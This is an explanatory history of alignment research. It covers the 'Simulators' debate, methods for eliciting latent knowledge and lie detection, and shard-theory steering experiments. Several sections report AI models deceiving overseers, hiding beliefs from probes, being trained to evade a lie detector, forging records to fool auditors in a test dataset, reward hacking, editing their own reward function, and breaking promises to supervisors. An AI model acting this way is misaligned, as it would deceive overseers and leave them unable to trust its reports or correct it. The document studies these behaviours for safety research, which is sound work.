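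In some cases the loss need not rise noticeably. A hash function turns a message into a code that is easy to compute from the message but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose every training text begins with a code, followed by the random message it was computed from. A model generating such a text has to write the code first and cannot then find a message that matches. But it can easily check whether the two match, so it can distinguish its own text from real text. Training does not determine how the model behaves after it detects a mismatch.

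These examples count against janus's claim that prediction training pushes a model towards rollouts indistinguishable from real text. The claim is true of a perfect predictor, but a model with near-perfect loss can still generate text that is very different from real text. Greenblatt noted that real models often get stuck repeating themselves, which people rarely do, though he was not certain that this was the same problem.

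Greenblatt's critics mostly defended the word "simulator". One argued that it makes clear that the model is distinct from its characters, whereas "predictor" leads people to ask whether GPT is an agent that wants to reduce its errors. Greenblatt conceded that the post had probably improved people's thinking on LessWrong on average.

### Can a predictor outdo the people it learned from?

Janus thought it could, and their main evidence was the Decision Transformer. This network learns to predict the next action in records of past behaviour, given how much reward followed. Its users then specify a high reward and carry out the actions it predicts. Janus wrote that the network had matched the best results in its field after training on random behaviour.

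A researcher corrected this in the comments. The paper that introduced the Decision Transformer had used random data only in a toy example, and the researcher's own team had since tried such data on harder tasks. In *RvS*, Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) tested the Decision Transformer on simulated walking robots, using a scale on which random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100. It averaged 3.9 after training on random data and 100.8 after training on a mixture of mediocre and expert data. Janus thanked the researcher and promised to correct the post.

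Other results from Emmons and colleagues give janus's general idea some support. In a set of mazes where success required joining parts of different recorded paths, a network that only imitated those paths averaged 16.7, while one that also received the goal's location averaged 53.5. But when the team asked a similar network for walking performance between mediocre and expert, it could only reproduce one or the other. A predictor can therefore sometimes improve on its examples, but how much depends on the data and on what users ask for.

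Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that predicting text can be much harder than writing it, so the training task continues to reward greater ability beyond the human level. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. The person who wrote it only had to multiply, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it, which is far harder. Anyone can make up a nonsense word such as "mongo", but giving "mongo" a 20% chance in advance would take an extraordinary understanding of the person who made it up. The results section of a scientific paper is even harder to predict, because the scientists themselves had to run the experiment to find out.

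Yudkowsky concluded that the task GPTs are trained on is different from being a human and harder, and that it would be surprising if they came to think as humans do. He ended by calling them predictors, not imitators or simulators.

Several readers accepted his point about ability but rejected this conclusion. One critic objected that he had compared a task with a level of skill. The critic argued that people also face tasks they never perform perfectly, such as predicting what they will see next, so those tasks are harder than "being a human" in the same sense. Yudkowsky confirmed that he had meant only that human ability is not enough to master the prediction task. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* agreed, but said this does not show what a trained network is, and likened the gap to the one Turner had found between training on reward and wanting reward. Alexander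 later made a related argument in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, saying that people are also predictors at the level where an AI is one, because their brains predict what they will sense next.

Yudkowsky and janus disagreed less than Yudkowsky's last line suggests. Under janus's thesis, a model's ability limits what it can simulate, and janus had written that an ideal predictor would be more formidable than anyone it predicts.

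### Where does the simulation take place?

In January 2024, during LessWrong's review of posts from 2022, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, wrote that the core thesis of "Simulators" was wrong. He took a simulator to be something that predicts a system by working out a rule for how it changes from one moment to the next, then applying that rule repeatedly. He doubted that a language model predicts people this way. He gave the example of an actor playing a historical figure, who, besides simulating that person, reads about the period, plans for difficult scenes, and solves problems using modern knowledge before working out how the character might have solved them. Habryka expected language models to rely on a great deal of this ordinary problem-solving.

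Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong user, replied that Habryka had misread the thesis. On Steiner's reading, the simulation is the text as it grows, and the model supplies the rule for each step. Janus did not claim that the network contains a working copy of the world, or that it predicts tokens by running one forward. Other commenters agreed, and one suggested distinguishing a "behavioral simulator", which reproduces the output of a process, from a "procedural simulator", which also reproduces its inner steps. Base models are clearly behavioral simulators, but probably not procedural ones.

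Habryka then asked what such a weak claim predicts. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, also advances a game step by step, so it might count as a simulator too. Steiner answered that nobody could show AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a game by the chess champion Magnus Carlsen and have it continue in Carlsen's style. A base model learns this kind of imitation because its training rewards matching the data, whereas AlphaZero's training rewards winning.

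Another commenter suggested a rule of thumb for guessing what a base model will write, which was to work out what sort of person or process most likely produced the text so far and ask what would come next. Habryka thought this merely restated the training task. He added that the rule must sometimes fail, because no real person knows as much as a language model. If the rule was meant only for base models, he did not see its relevance, because those were "basically irrelevant these days". The commenter confirmed that it was meant only for base models and agreed that it does not work for post-trained models.

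Habryka was mainly concerned about the conclusions readers had drawn. He had seen people argue that base models could have no awareness of their own situation, that language models could never exceed human performance, and that making them larger was safe because it would only produce more faithful simulations. He thought "Simulators" itself implied these claims. That is hard to accept for the claim about human performance, since janus had argued the opposite. But he did find a clear overstatement on LessWrong's own page about the theory, which said that models learn the mechanics underlying our world. Even the commenter who had defended the post called that an overclaim.

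Steiner's reading fits the original text better, and it makes the thesis true but modest. On this reading, the thesis describes what happens when software samples from a model, but not how the network computes its probabilities. A less sympathetic reviewer criticized this omission, arguing that it explains little to say a model wrote a sentence because it was simulating someone who would write it.

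Researchers still disagree about whether language models can simulate certain systems, so *Heads or Tails* (2025) proposed a formal definition of simulation. Under this definition, a simulation succeeds if a likeness of the original system appears to an observer. Someone could therefore judge that a model simulates a person without first determining how the network works internally.

### What janus thought of it later

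In the same review, janus wrote that "Simulators" mostly made obvious and uncontroversial points, and that most people who found it controversial had misunderstood it. Janus thought the post was valuable because it named things that experienced users had already noticed. A user called nostalgebraist also found nothing new in it on first reading, but later realised that many separate objections to what people said about GPT came down to one, that those people were not thinking of GPT as a simulator. Nostalgebraist was puzzled that readers who agreed with the post kept making the same mistakes.

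Janus grew tired of requests to defend ideas they had mostly formed two years before writing them down. They were surprised but glad when *Nature* accepted a paper that presented the same ideas to academics. They also listed remaining work, such as making the comparison with physics precise and finding out whether deception could arise in a simulator. Janus wrote that they would feel they had "failed abysmally" if "Simulators" turned out to be their most important contribution to alignment.

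## 2022–2026: Experiments on eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center studied the latent knowledge problem theoretically and wanted a method that would work in every case anyone could describe. In 2022, machine learning researchers began testing methods on real language models. Many of them cited the center's 2021 report, but they asked the easier question of how well a method works on existing models.

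### Looking for truth without labels

A probe trained on people's answers may learn what those people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid this by using no answers, relying instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The software writes out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" (x⁺) and once by "No" (x⁻), and records the model's activations for both texts. It then subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word came last. A linear probe p turns what remains into a probability that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss,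 averaged over all the questions:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is zero when at least one of them is 0, which discourages the probe from outputting 50% for everything.

| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
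| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give "yes" an 85% chance. But the loss stays the same if the two probabilities are swapped. The method therefore sorts questions into two groups but doesn't determine which group has the answer "yes". In their tests, Burns and colleagues tried both ways of labeling the groups and kept the more accurate result.

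"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten datasets, which covered film reviews, news topics, short stories and common sense, among other subjects. The averages leave out one model because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. The method also worked when trained on one dataset and tested on another, which suggests that the models represent something related to truth in a similar way across subjects.

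Burns and colleagues then tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with questions that had wrong answers. Most models stayed about as accurate, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests it could still detect the right answers when the model's output was wrong. However, starting with correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have fallen simply because the prompt was unfamiliar. Burns and colleagues did not test models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test.

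"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" (2022) cites the 2021 report, describing the report's problem as a worst-case theoretical one and its own as empirical. It also thanks Christiano and Beth Barnes for discussions. Its method does not meet the report's standard, because the human simulator, which reports what a human observer would believe, could also be confident and never contradict itself, and so achieve a loss of zero.

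### Why consistency was not enough

Critics on the forums soon found related problems. In December 2022, the month the paper appeared, one suggested that a model able to play many roles might contain many features that look like truth. In March 2023 Fabien Roger of Redwood Research reported that he had built several different probes with low loss and high accuracy. In May Scott Emmons pointed out that in the paper's own results, principal component analysis did 97–98% as well as its method. This standard statistical technique finds the direction in which activations vary most and ignores consistency.

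That summer Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann published *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They found that contrast-consistent search sometimes learned features unrelated to truth, and argued that consistency alone could never guarantee that a probe had identified a representation of truth.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, acknowledged these critics and added a proof. Most of this group worked at Google DeepMind, and Vikrant Varma had entered the 2022 prize contest on latent knowledge with two colleagues. The proof takes any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let the probe give p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is then

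[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

The second term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. A probe that counts letters therefore gets the lowest possible loss, and the formula does not favour truth over the number of letters.

A second proof covers probes that give less extreme probabilities. One can make any probe's answers fit any pattern by reversing its answers to chosen questions, for example by changing 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8. This leaves the loss unchanged once a small correction removes the formula's unintended bias toward low probabilities.

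The proofs show that such probes exist, but the probes might not be simple, or training might never find them. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. In one, they ended each prompt about a film review with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The accuracy of contrast-consistent search and two other methods that use no labels fell to 50%, no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes had learned to detect the added word instead.

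In a more realistic version, the prompt described a film expert called Alice and gave her opinion of the review, also chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. The prompt never stated her answer to the final question, but almost half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted it anyway. The other methods mostly gave the right topic.

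The wording of the prompt also affected the results. On a set of questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions from models, the methods did better when the prompt included an instruction to interpret each question literally. A probe that detected the model's knowledge should have worked as well without that instruction.

These failures happened in a real model, so they are stronger evidence against the method than the 2021 report's hypothetical counterexamples. They do not establish exactly what the probes learned. In the experiment with the film expert, a probe might track Alice's opinion, or it might only detect whether the last word of the prompt matched the word she had used.

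Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have similar trouble even if they tested for more kinds of consistency. To predict text from the internet, a model needs to represent what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs are about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Burns had hoped that there would be only a few features this consistent, so that researchers could list them and pick out the right one, but Farquhar and colleagues thought there would be many.

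The paper cited the 2021 report for the goal of finding out what a model knows, with the aim of detecting dishonesty. A probe trained on correct labels worked well throughout the paper's experiments. This does not solve the original problem, because nobody can supply correct labels for questions that only the AI understands.

Some researchers still tried to repair the method. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) started from the same diagnosis, that the most prominent remaining difference between the two texts may not be the one that matters. It sorted the activations into clusters and normalised each cluster separately. This may remove a distraction such as a stray word, but a character's beliefs are harder to remove because they closely resemble knowledge.

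### Diamonds in Python and models that err on cue

Researchers can't check a method on questions whose answers they don't know, so they began to build tests, including a recreation of the vault, in which they knew the answers but withheld them from the method.

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) wrote thousands of short Python programs in which a list called a vault starts out containing a diamond. Lines of code then act as a robber and a protector. Three measurements then check how shiny and how hard the contents are, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock after other code has fixed the shine reading and the description, so all three measurements look right even though the diamond is gone.

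A language model first learns to predict the measurements. The task is then to turn it into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones. The detector may learn from 5,000 simple programs without tampering and 20,000 others, 10% of which are unlabelled fakes.

One technique uses failed tampering. If only two of the three measurements look right, something odd probably happened, so a probe can learn to recognize tampering from these cases and then check for it when all three look right. Christiano helped devise this technique and one other.

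Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. The other three datasets were harder. One consisted of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may forge a bank's website to deceive the auditors. The technique based on failed tampering did best there but was far from perfect. Another contained computer functions that pass their tests but are wrong, such as an "add" function that returns 2x and is tested only on 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No technique clearly improved on the baselines for these functions.

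Roger and colleagues called their work "heavily influenced" by the 2021 report and took the vault directly from it. They did not claim to meet the report's standard, and they expected their techniques to fail seriously in some central cases. They also noted that none of the tampering came from an AI trying to avoid detection. They argued that tampering might be easier to detect than other hidden knowledge, because failed attempts leave evidence.

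In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained "quirky" models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic error when the name is "Bob". In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it rejects 25 + 13 = 38 and accepts 25 + 13 = 48. They made 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve datasets.

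"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" describes models finetuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The paper reports training a probe on Alice's easy questions and testing it on Bob's hard ones. Since Alice's answers are always right, the probe could learn to detect either which statements are true or what the model is about to say. Testing on Bob's questions can show which one it learned, because there the model's answers can be false. The two reporters in the vault problem are hard to tell apart in training for the same reason.

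The best probe mostly tracked the truth rather than Bob's answers. Mallen and colleagues scored probes by the chance that a true statement gets a higher score than a false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A probe that imitated Bob scored 0.53 on average, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best probe in the main test scored 0.79, closing about three-quarters of that gap. When the questions were no harder than those in training, it closed 89% of the gap.

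Probes on the middle layers of a network tended to find the truth, while those on later layers sometimes copied the model's output. Contrast-consistent search, whose main advantage was meant to be that it could train on data without labels, closed 54% of the gap when it trained only on Alice's easy questions and just 15% when it trained on all the data. Encouragingly, it rarely learned to copy the model's output.

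Mallen and colleagues wrote that they were extending the approach in the 2021 report. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group where Alex Mallen worked, also credits Christiano and colleagues with identifying the problem and says that its work builds on contrast-consistent search. The quirky models are good evidence that a network can represent a correct answer while writing a wrong one. But they are an easier case than the one described in the report, because they make simple errors after a keyword and were not trained to hide anything from a probe.

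### Explaining why the sensors agree

Meanwhile, the Alignment Research Center kept working on the theory. In November 2022 Christiano proposed what he called mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to detect tampering without translating an AI's knowledge into human terms. When the vault works normally, all the sensors report a diamond because a diamond is there. If they all report one after a theft, some other mechanism inside the predictor has made them agree. A detector would only need to flag that the sensors no longer agree for the usual reason.

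Doing this rigorously requires defining what counts as the reason for an agreement. Suppose three sensors each report a diamond half the time. If they were unconnected, all three would report one together only 12.5% of the time. If the network predicts that this happens 50% of the time, something must connect them, and the presence of a diamond would explain the connection. The center's theorists want to find explanations like this for how real networks behave. They call them heuristic explanations because they give estimates and, unlike proofs, may be revised when someone finds another connection.

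This research addresses why a reporter's answers are consistent, a question the 2021 report left open. It also keeps the report's ambition, since a detector based on an understanding of the mechanism behind this consistency might work however the AI represented the world. Roger and colleagues took the idea of using several measurements from this research, but in 2023 they still described the research as preliminary theory.

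Mallen and colleagues tried a much simpler anomaly detector. They recorded the outputs of probes on every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a multidimensional bell curve to them, and flagged any answer that fell unusually far from the centre. The detector distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95. This is promising, but the detector only measures how unusual the activations are and doesn't explain the network. It would miss an AI that tampered with sensors if its probe outputs still looked normal.

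### Weak supervisors, secret words and lie detectors

Collin Burns joined OpenAI, where in December 2023 he and others published research on weak-to-strong generalisation. They studied whether people can draw out a capable model's knowledge by training it on labels that contain mistakes. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor to label the data, then trained a larger model on those labels.

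Researchers measure success by how much of a performance gap the larger model closes. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, and the larger one would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. If the larger model reaches 75% when trained on the small model's labels, it has closed three-quarters of the gap. A larger model that reproduced the small model's mistakes would close none of it, making it the equivalent of the human simulator. Mallen and colleagues adapted this measure for their quirky models. The measure is a limited test of the original problem because a small model's mistakes may be easier to correct than the mistakes people make about things they cannot understand.

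Other researchers gave models something specific to hide. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, the game in which a player describes a word without saying it. The word did not appear in the training data or the prompt, so the model had to infer it. Tools that examine the model's activations recovered the word, but so did methods that use only its written output. The researchers called this a proof of concept, and the secret was easy to find because the model kept giving hints about it.

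*Split Personality Training* (2026) took another approach by training a second persona inside a model to report on the model's latent knowledge. It cited the 2021 report as a reason to look for such methods, along with evidence from contrast-consistent search and quirky models that networks contain truths that do not appear in their outputs.

By 2026 researchers had enough lie detectors to compare them, with discouraging results. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four detectors on 31 models whose prompts told them to lie or gave them another reason to. All four worked better on more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs, and confirmed from their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models.

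Only a detector that read the models' written reasoning still performed well, with an accuracy of 0.82. This was partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the models' beliefs, which favoured models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concluded that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

Later evidence also supported Farquhar and colleagues' worry about characters. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and collected 8,916 answers. Many of the eight probes failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the test compared true and false answers from the same character. One explanation is that a probe tracks what the character believes is true.

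*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for reading knowledge that a model withholds, and cites contrast-consistent search as one of its predecessors. The researchers also took the role of breaker and successfully trained a model to evade the method, so they recommend using it as one signal among several. This is sensible for an audit but falls well short of the worst-case standard.

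Evasion matters even more if developers use a detector during training and penalise the answers it flags. This can make a model more honest, or it can teach the model to fool the detector, a difficulty that the penalties in the 2021 report also ran into. Honesty is more likely if the detector catches most lies and training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

### Turning activations into text

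A probe tests for one thing at a time, which a researcher has to choose in advance. More recent tools describe a model's activations in ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, built at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives activations and writes a description of them. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close.

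This closely resembles the most popular type of winning entry in the 2022 contest, in which a reporter's answers had to help a second AI. The resemblance alone does not show that Anthropic took the idea from the contest, although Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the paper, won a prize in the contest for a different proposal.

The organisers' counterexample still applies, since a description could mislead human readers while its wording hides the information the second copy needs to reconstruct the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training does not explicitly reward faithful or even readable descriptions.

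In practice the descriptions are readable, and they became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models tested. When Anthropic used them to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, they revealed cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. In another test, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the descriptions did better than those without, and sometimes succeeded even when they could not see the misaligned model's training data.

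An audit that relies only on behaviour can miss a misaligned model that recognises it is being tested. In December 2026, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* listed this among the limits of fixed tests. OpenAI also observes real use and runs AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that the company's audits could catch a model trained to openly sabotage Anthropic. A model that concealed its aims would be a harder test and more like the AI in the vault.

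Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both recently prioritized practical tools like these over a complete account of how networks work. DeepMind's interpretability team announced this shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Researchers had hoped to break networks down into clear features, each standing for one concept, but the features turned out to be vague. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, the features generally did no better than simpler methods at lie detection and similar tasks.

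Anthropic's team followed a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Cooney's most reliable detector depended on a model's written reasoning.

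Lindsey reports that translating activations into text is proving workable, and that Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools on deployed models. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Using them alongside other checks resembles the 2021 report's advice to combine many imperfect reporters.

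## 2023–2026: Experiments that followed from shard theory

In early 2023, Alex Turner and his students looked for shards inside a small maze-solving network and began editing its activations as well as reading them. Turner agreed with critics that shard theory needed more precision, and he hoped to get it by learning how motivation works in a real network.

### The mouse and the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network in earlier research. It controls a mouse that starts at the bottom left of a maze and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese. During training the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right.

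In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the top-right corner. They used about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the paths to the two separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner.

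Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed in advance to test the second of these. If an agent simply values cheese and discounts later rewards, cheese that is d steps away is worth 10γᵈ, where γ is slightly below 1. Cheese twelve steps away is then worth the same whether it is just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. Turner expected training to have tied cheese-seeking to the sight of nearby cheese, so that the mouse would prefer the cheese behind the wall, and the data supported this prediction.

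One reader warned that such results can be misleading when the factors are correlated. The team found that the two distances from the fork are closely correlated. But when it repeated the analysis with 200 random combinations of factors, the effect never changed direction. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, some of the analyses had no predictive value.

Before releasing any results, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, asked readers for forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. One question was whether the network had a single goal, several goals active in different contexts, or something stranger. Three readers gave a single goal a probability of 10% or less, and two of them thought "something stranger" was most likely. A fourth, who had been studying a similar network, gave a single goal 80%.

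Another reader expected straight-line distance to matter more than steps, because approaching nearby cheese would be the easiest thing for an image-processing network to learn. This reader had talked to the team and may have picked up hints. Still, people could reach both of Turner's main predictions about behaviour without shard theory, so the results are only weak evidence for it over other views. A different reader suggested that forecasters also write down what they would expect if a particular assumption were false, so that they couldn't explain away a failed prediction and keep the assumption they liked best.

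### Moving the mouse by hand

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found eleven with high values wherever the cheese was. To check what these eleven do, they replaced the channels' activations with ones recorded in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

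The team then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value. The mouse often walked past the real cheese to the part of the maze that matched the activation's position. This worked best for places near the usual route to the top right. In medium-sized mazes, the network gave each correct step towards the chosen square a probability of about 65% on average, and about 70% when the team edited all eleven channels. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must also track it in ways the team had not found.

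For the largest mazes, Turner roughly estimated that such edits would get the mouse to the top left 50% of the time and to the bottom right 14% of the time. Readers' estimates of the chance that editing 0.01% of the activations would be enough to redirect the mouse in most mazes had ranged from 1% to 40%. The edit changed far less than 0.01% of the activations but did not redirect the mouse reliably, so neither the optimists nor the doubters were clearly right.

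The experiment with the most influence on later work was also the simplest. The team recorded the layer's activations with the cheese in the maze and again without it, and called the difference the cheese vector:

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

They then subtracted v from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability that the mouse would choose the cheese at the fork fell from 81% to 3%. Adding v instead had almost no effect, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was in nearly the same place. Subtracting v probably hides the cheese from the network rather than weakening a general tendency to seek cheese.

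One commenter similarly suggested that the eleven channels might hold the network's belief about where the cheese is rather than a motive. Turner agreed that editing beliefs would not be enough to control a much smarter agent, but replied that any motive in a network has to be made of parts that don't individually look like motives.

The maze study shows that one small network's behaviour depends on context in a way that a single goal does not capture. Another commenter suspected that slightly better training would produce a mouse that always goes for the cheese, but Turner doubted it. The study provides no evidence about the later stages of the theory, in which shards bargain over plans and protect themselves from change.

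### Steering language models

In January 2023, after seeing the cheese vector work in only a few mazes, Turner gave a 60% chance that the same trick could quickly change what language models value. He and other colleagues tried it on GPT-2-XL, a base model OpenAI released in 2019. They described the method, activation addition, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023).

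The user picks two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", runs the model on each, and records the activations h₊ and h₋ at one layer. The difference between them is the steering vector. When the model processes a new prompt, the software changes the activations h at that layer to

h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The number c sets the strength of the effect. Given "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL normally continues with an insult. With the love vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Turner and colleagues chose the most striking of three attempts for examples like this, but they also measured the effects more systematically:

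| What they measured | Model | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations that mention weddings | GPT-2-XL | about 2% | over 90% |
| Average toxicity score | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 |
| Average toxicity score | Llama 3 | 0.114 | 0.108 |
| Negative film reviews continued positively | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% |
| Negative film reviews continued positively | Llama 3 | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Positive film reviews continued negatively | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% |
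| Positive film reviews continued negatively | Llama 3 | 13.8% | 26.8% |

The wedding vector barely affected GPT-2-XL's answers to factual questions on other subjects. In the film review tests, however, steering made the text 1.5 to 3 times less fluent by the paper's measure. Turner and colleagues reported the best result so far at turning negative reviews positive, but they used Llama 3, while the competing methods ran on older models. On OPT, one competing method was better at turning negative reviews positive and positive reviews negative, though its text was much less fluent.

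The team also spent an hour trying to find a vector that made GPT-2-XL speak French, without success. A vector for art did not make it discuss art noticeably more. Users have to find a suitable layer and strength by trial and error, and nobody had checked how steering affects a model's reasoning. Prompting did worse than steering in the toxicity test, but that test used OPT, a base model not trained to follow instructions. Later comparisons on newer models, covering hundreds of concepts, found that written instructions controlled the models better than the steering methods then available.

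Researchers had steered networks before Turner did. They could add a smile to a generated face by shifting an image generator's internal values in a fixed direction. In 2020 Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues used a classifier to adjust a language model's activations as it wrote, and in 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors through slow optimisation. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a method similar to Turner's, using probes to decide where to add a vector that makes answers more truthful. Turner's method was new because it needed only two prompts and no optimisation. He has said that research on "truth vectors" inspired the cheese vector, so that research influenced the method at least as much as shard theory did.

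*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, by Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, made the method less dependent on the choice of a single pair of prompts. They averaged the difference over many pairs of examples with and without a behaviour, such as made-up and factual answers, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt. Turner and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic were co-authors.

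### Do trained models come to want reward?

Turner had argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent's motives without necessarily becoming one of them. By 2025 language models were cheating on programming tasks often enough that people asked him whether he had been wrong. He answered that "reward hacking" covers two different things. One is finding an unintended way to do what the tests measure, as when a model writes the expected answers into its code so that the tests pass. The other is seeking the reward itself, as when a model rewrites the program that computes its reward. His 2022 argument was about the second, and he thought researchers had seen almost only the first.

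Turner's main evidence was a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained Claude on tasks that encouraged progressively worse cheating, then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. By his count, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, but a model could have other reasons to leave the reward function alone. Turner points out that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may just mean that it wants to do well.

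Some forum users thought his distinction offered little reassurance. One agreed that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, would probably not short-circuit its own reward, but thought that in some kinds of coding it wanted to "solve the task", where the task is closer to whatever earns reward than to what the user intended. The commenter thought that if this tendency grew, it could be dangerous for much the same reasons as a desire for reward.

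Other experiments examined when models pursue reward at the expense of the task. A model that grades its own summaries, for example, can get a higher reward either by writing better summaries or by inflating its grades. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that the immediate incentive to inflate grades disappears if the grades don't determine the reward, at least in models of current size. In *Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026), reinforcement learning taught models to pursue a visible payoff, such as an account balance or a score. The models continued to pursue it in kinds of tasks they had not been trained on, at the expense of the real task.

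Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and OpenAI ran the most direct test so far. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem Turner had described. As long as the grader (the program that scores a model's output) rewards what the developers want, a model that aims for high scores behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. So they trained two copies of a model on invented documents to change what each believed about the grader. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set implied the reverse.

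Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The test used two checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning that produced o3. This is how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
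| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

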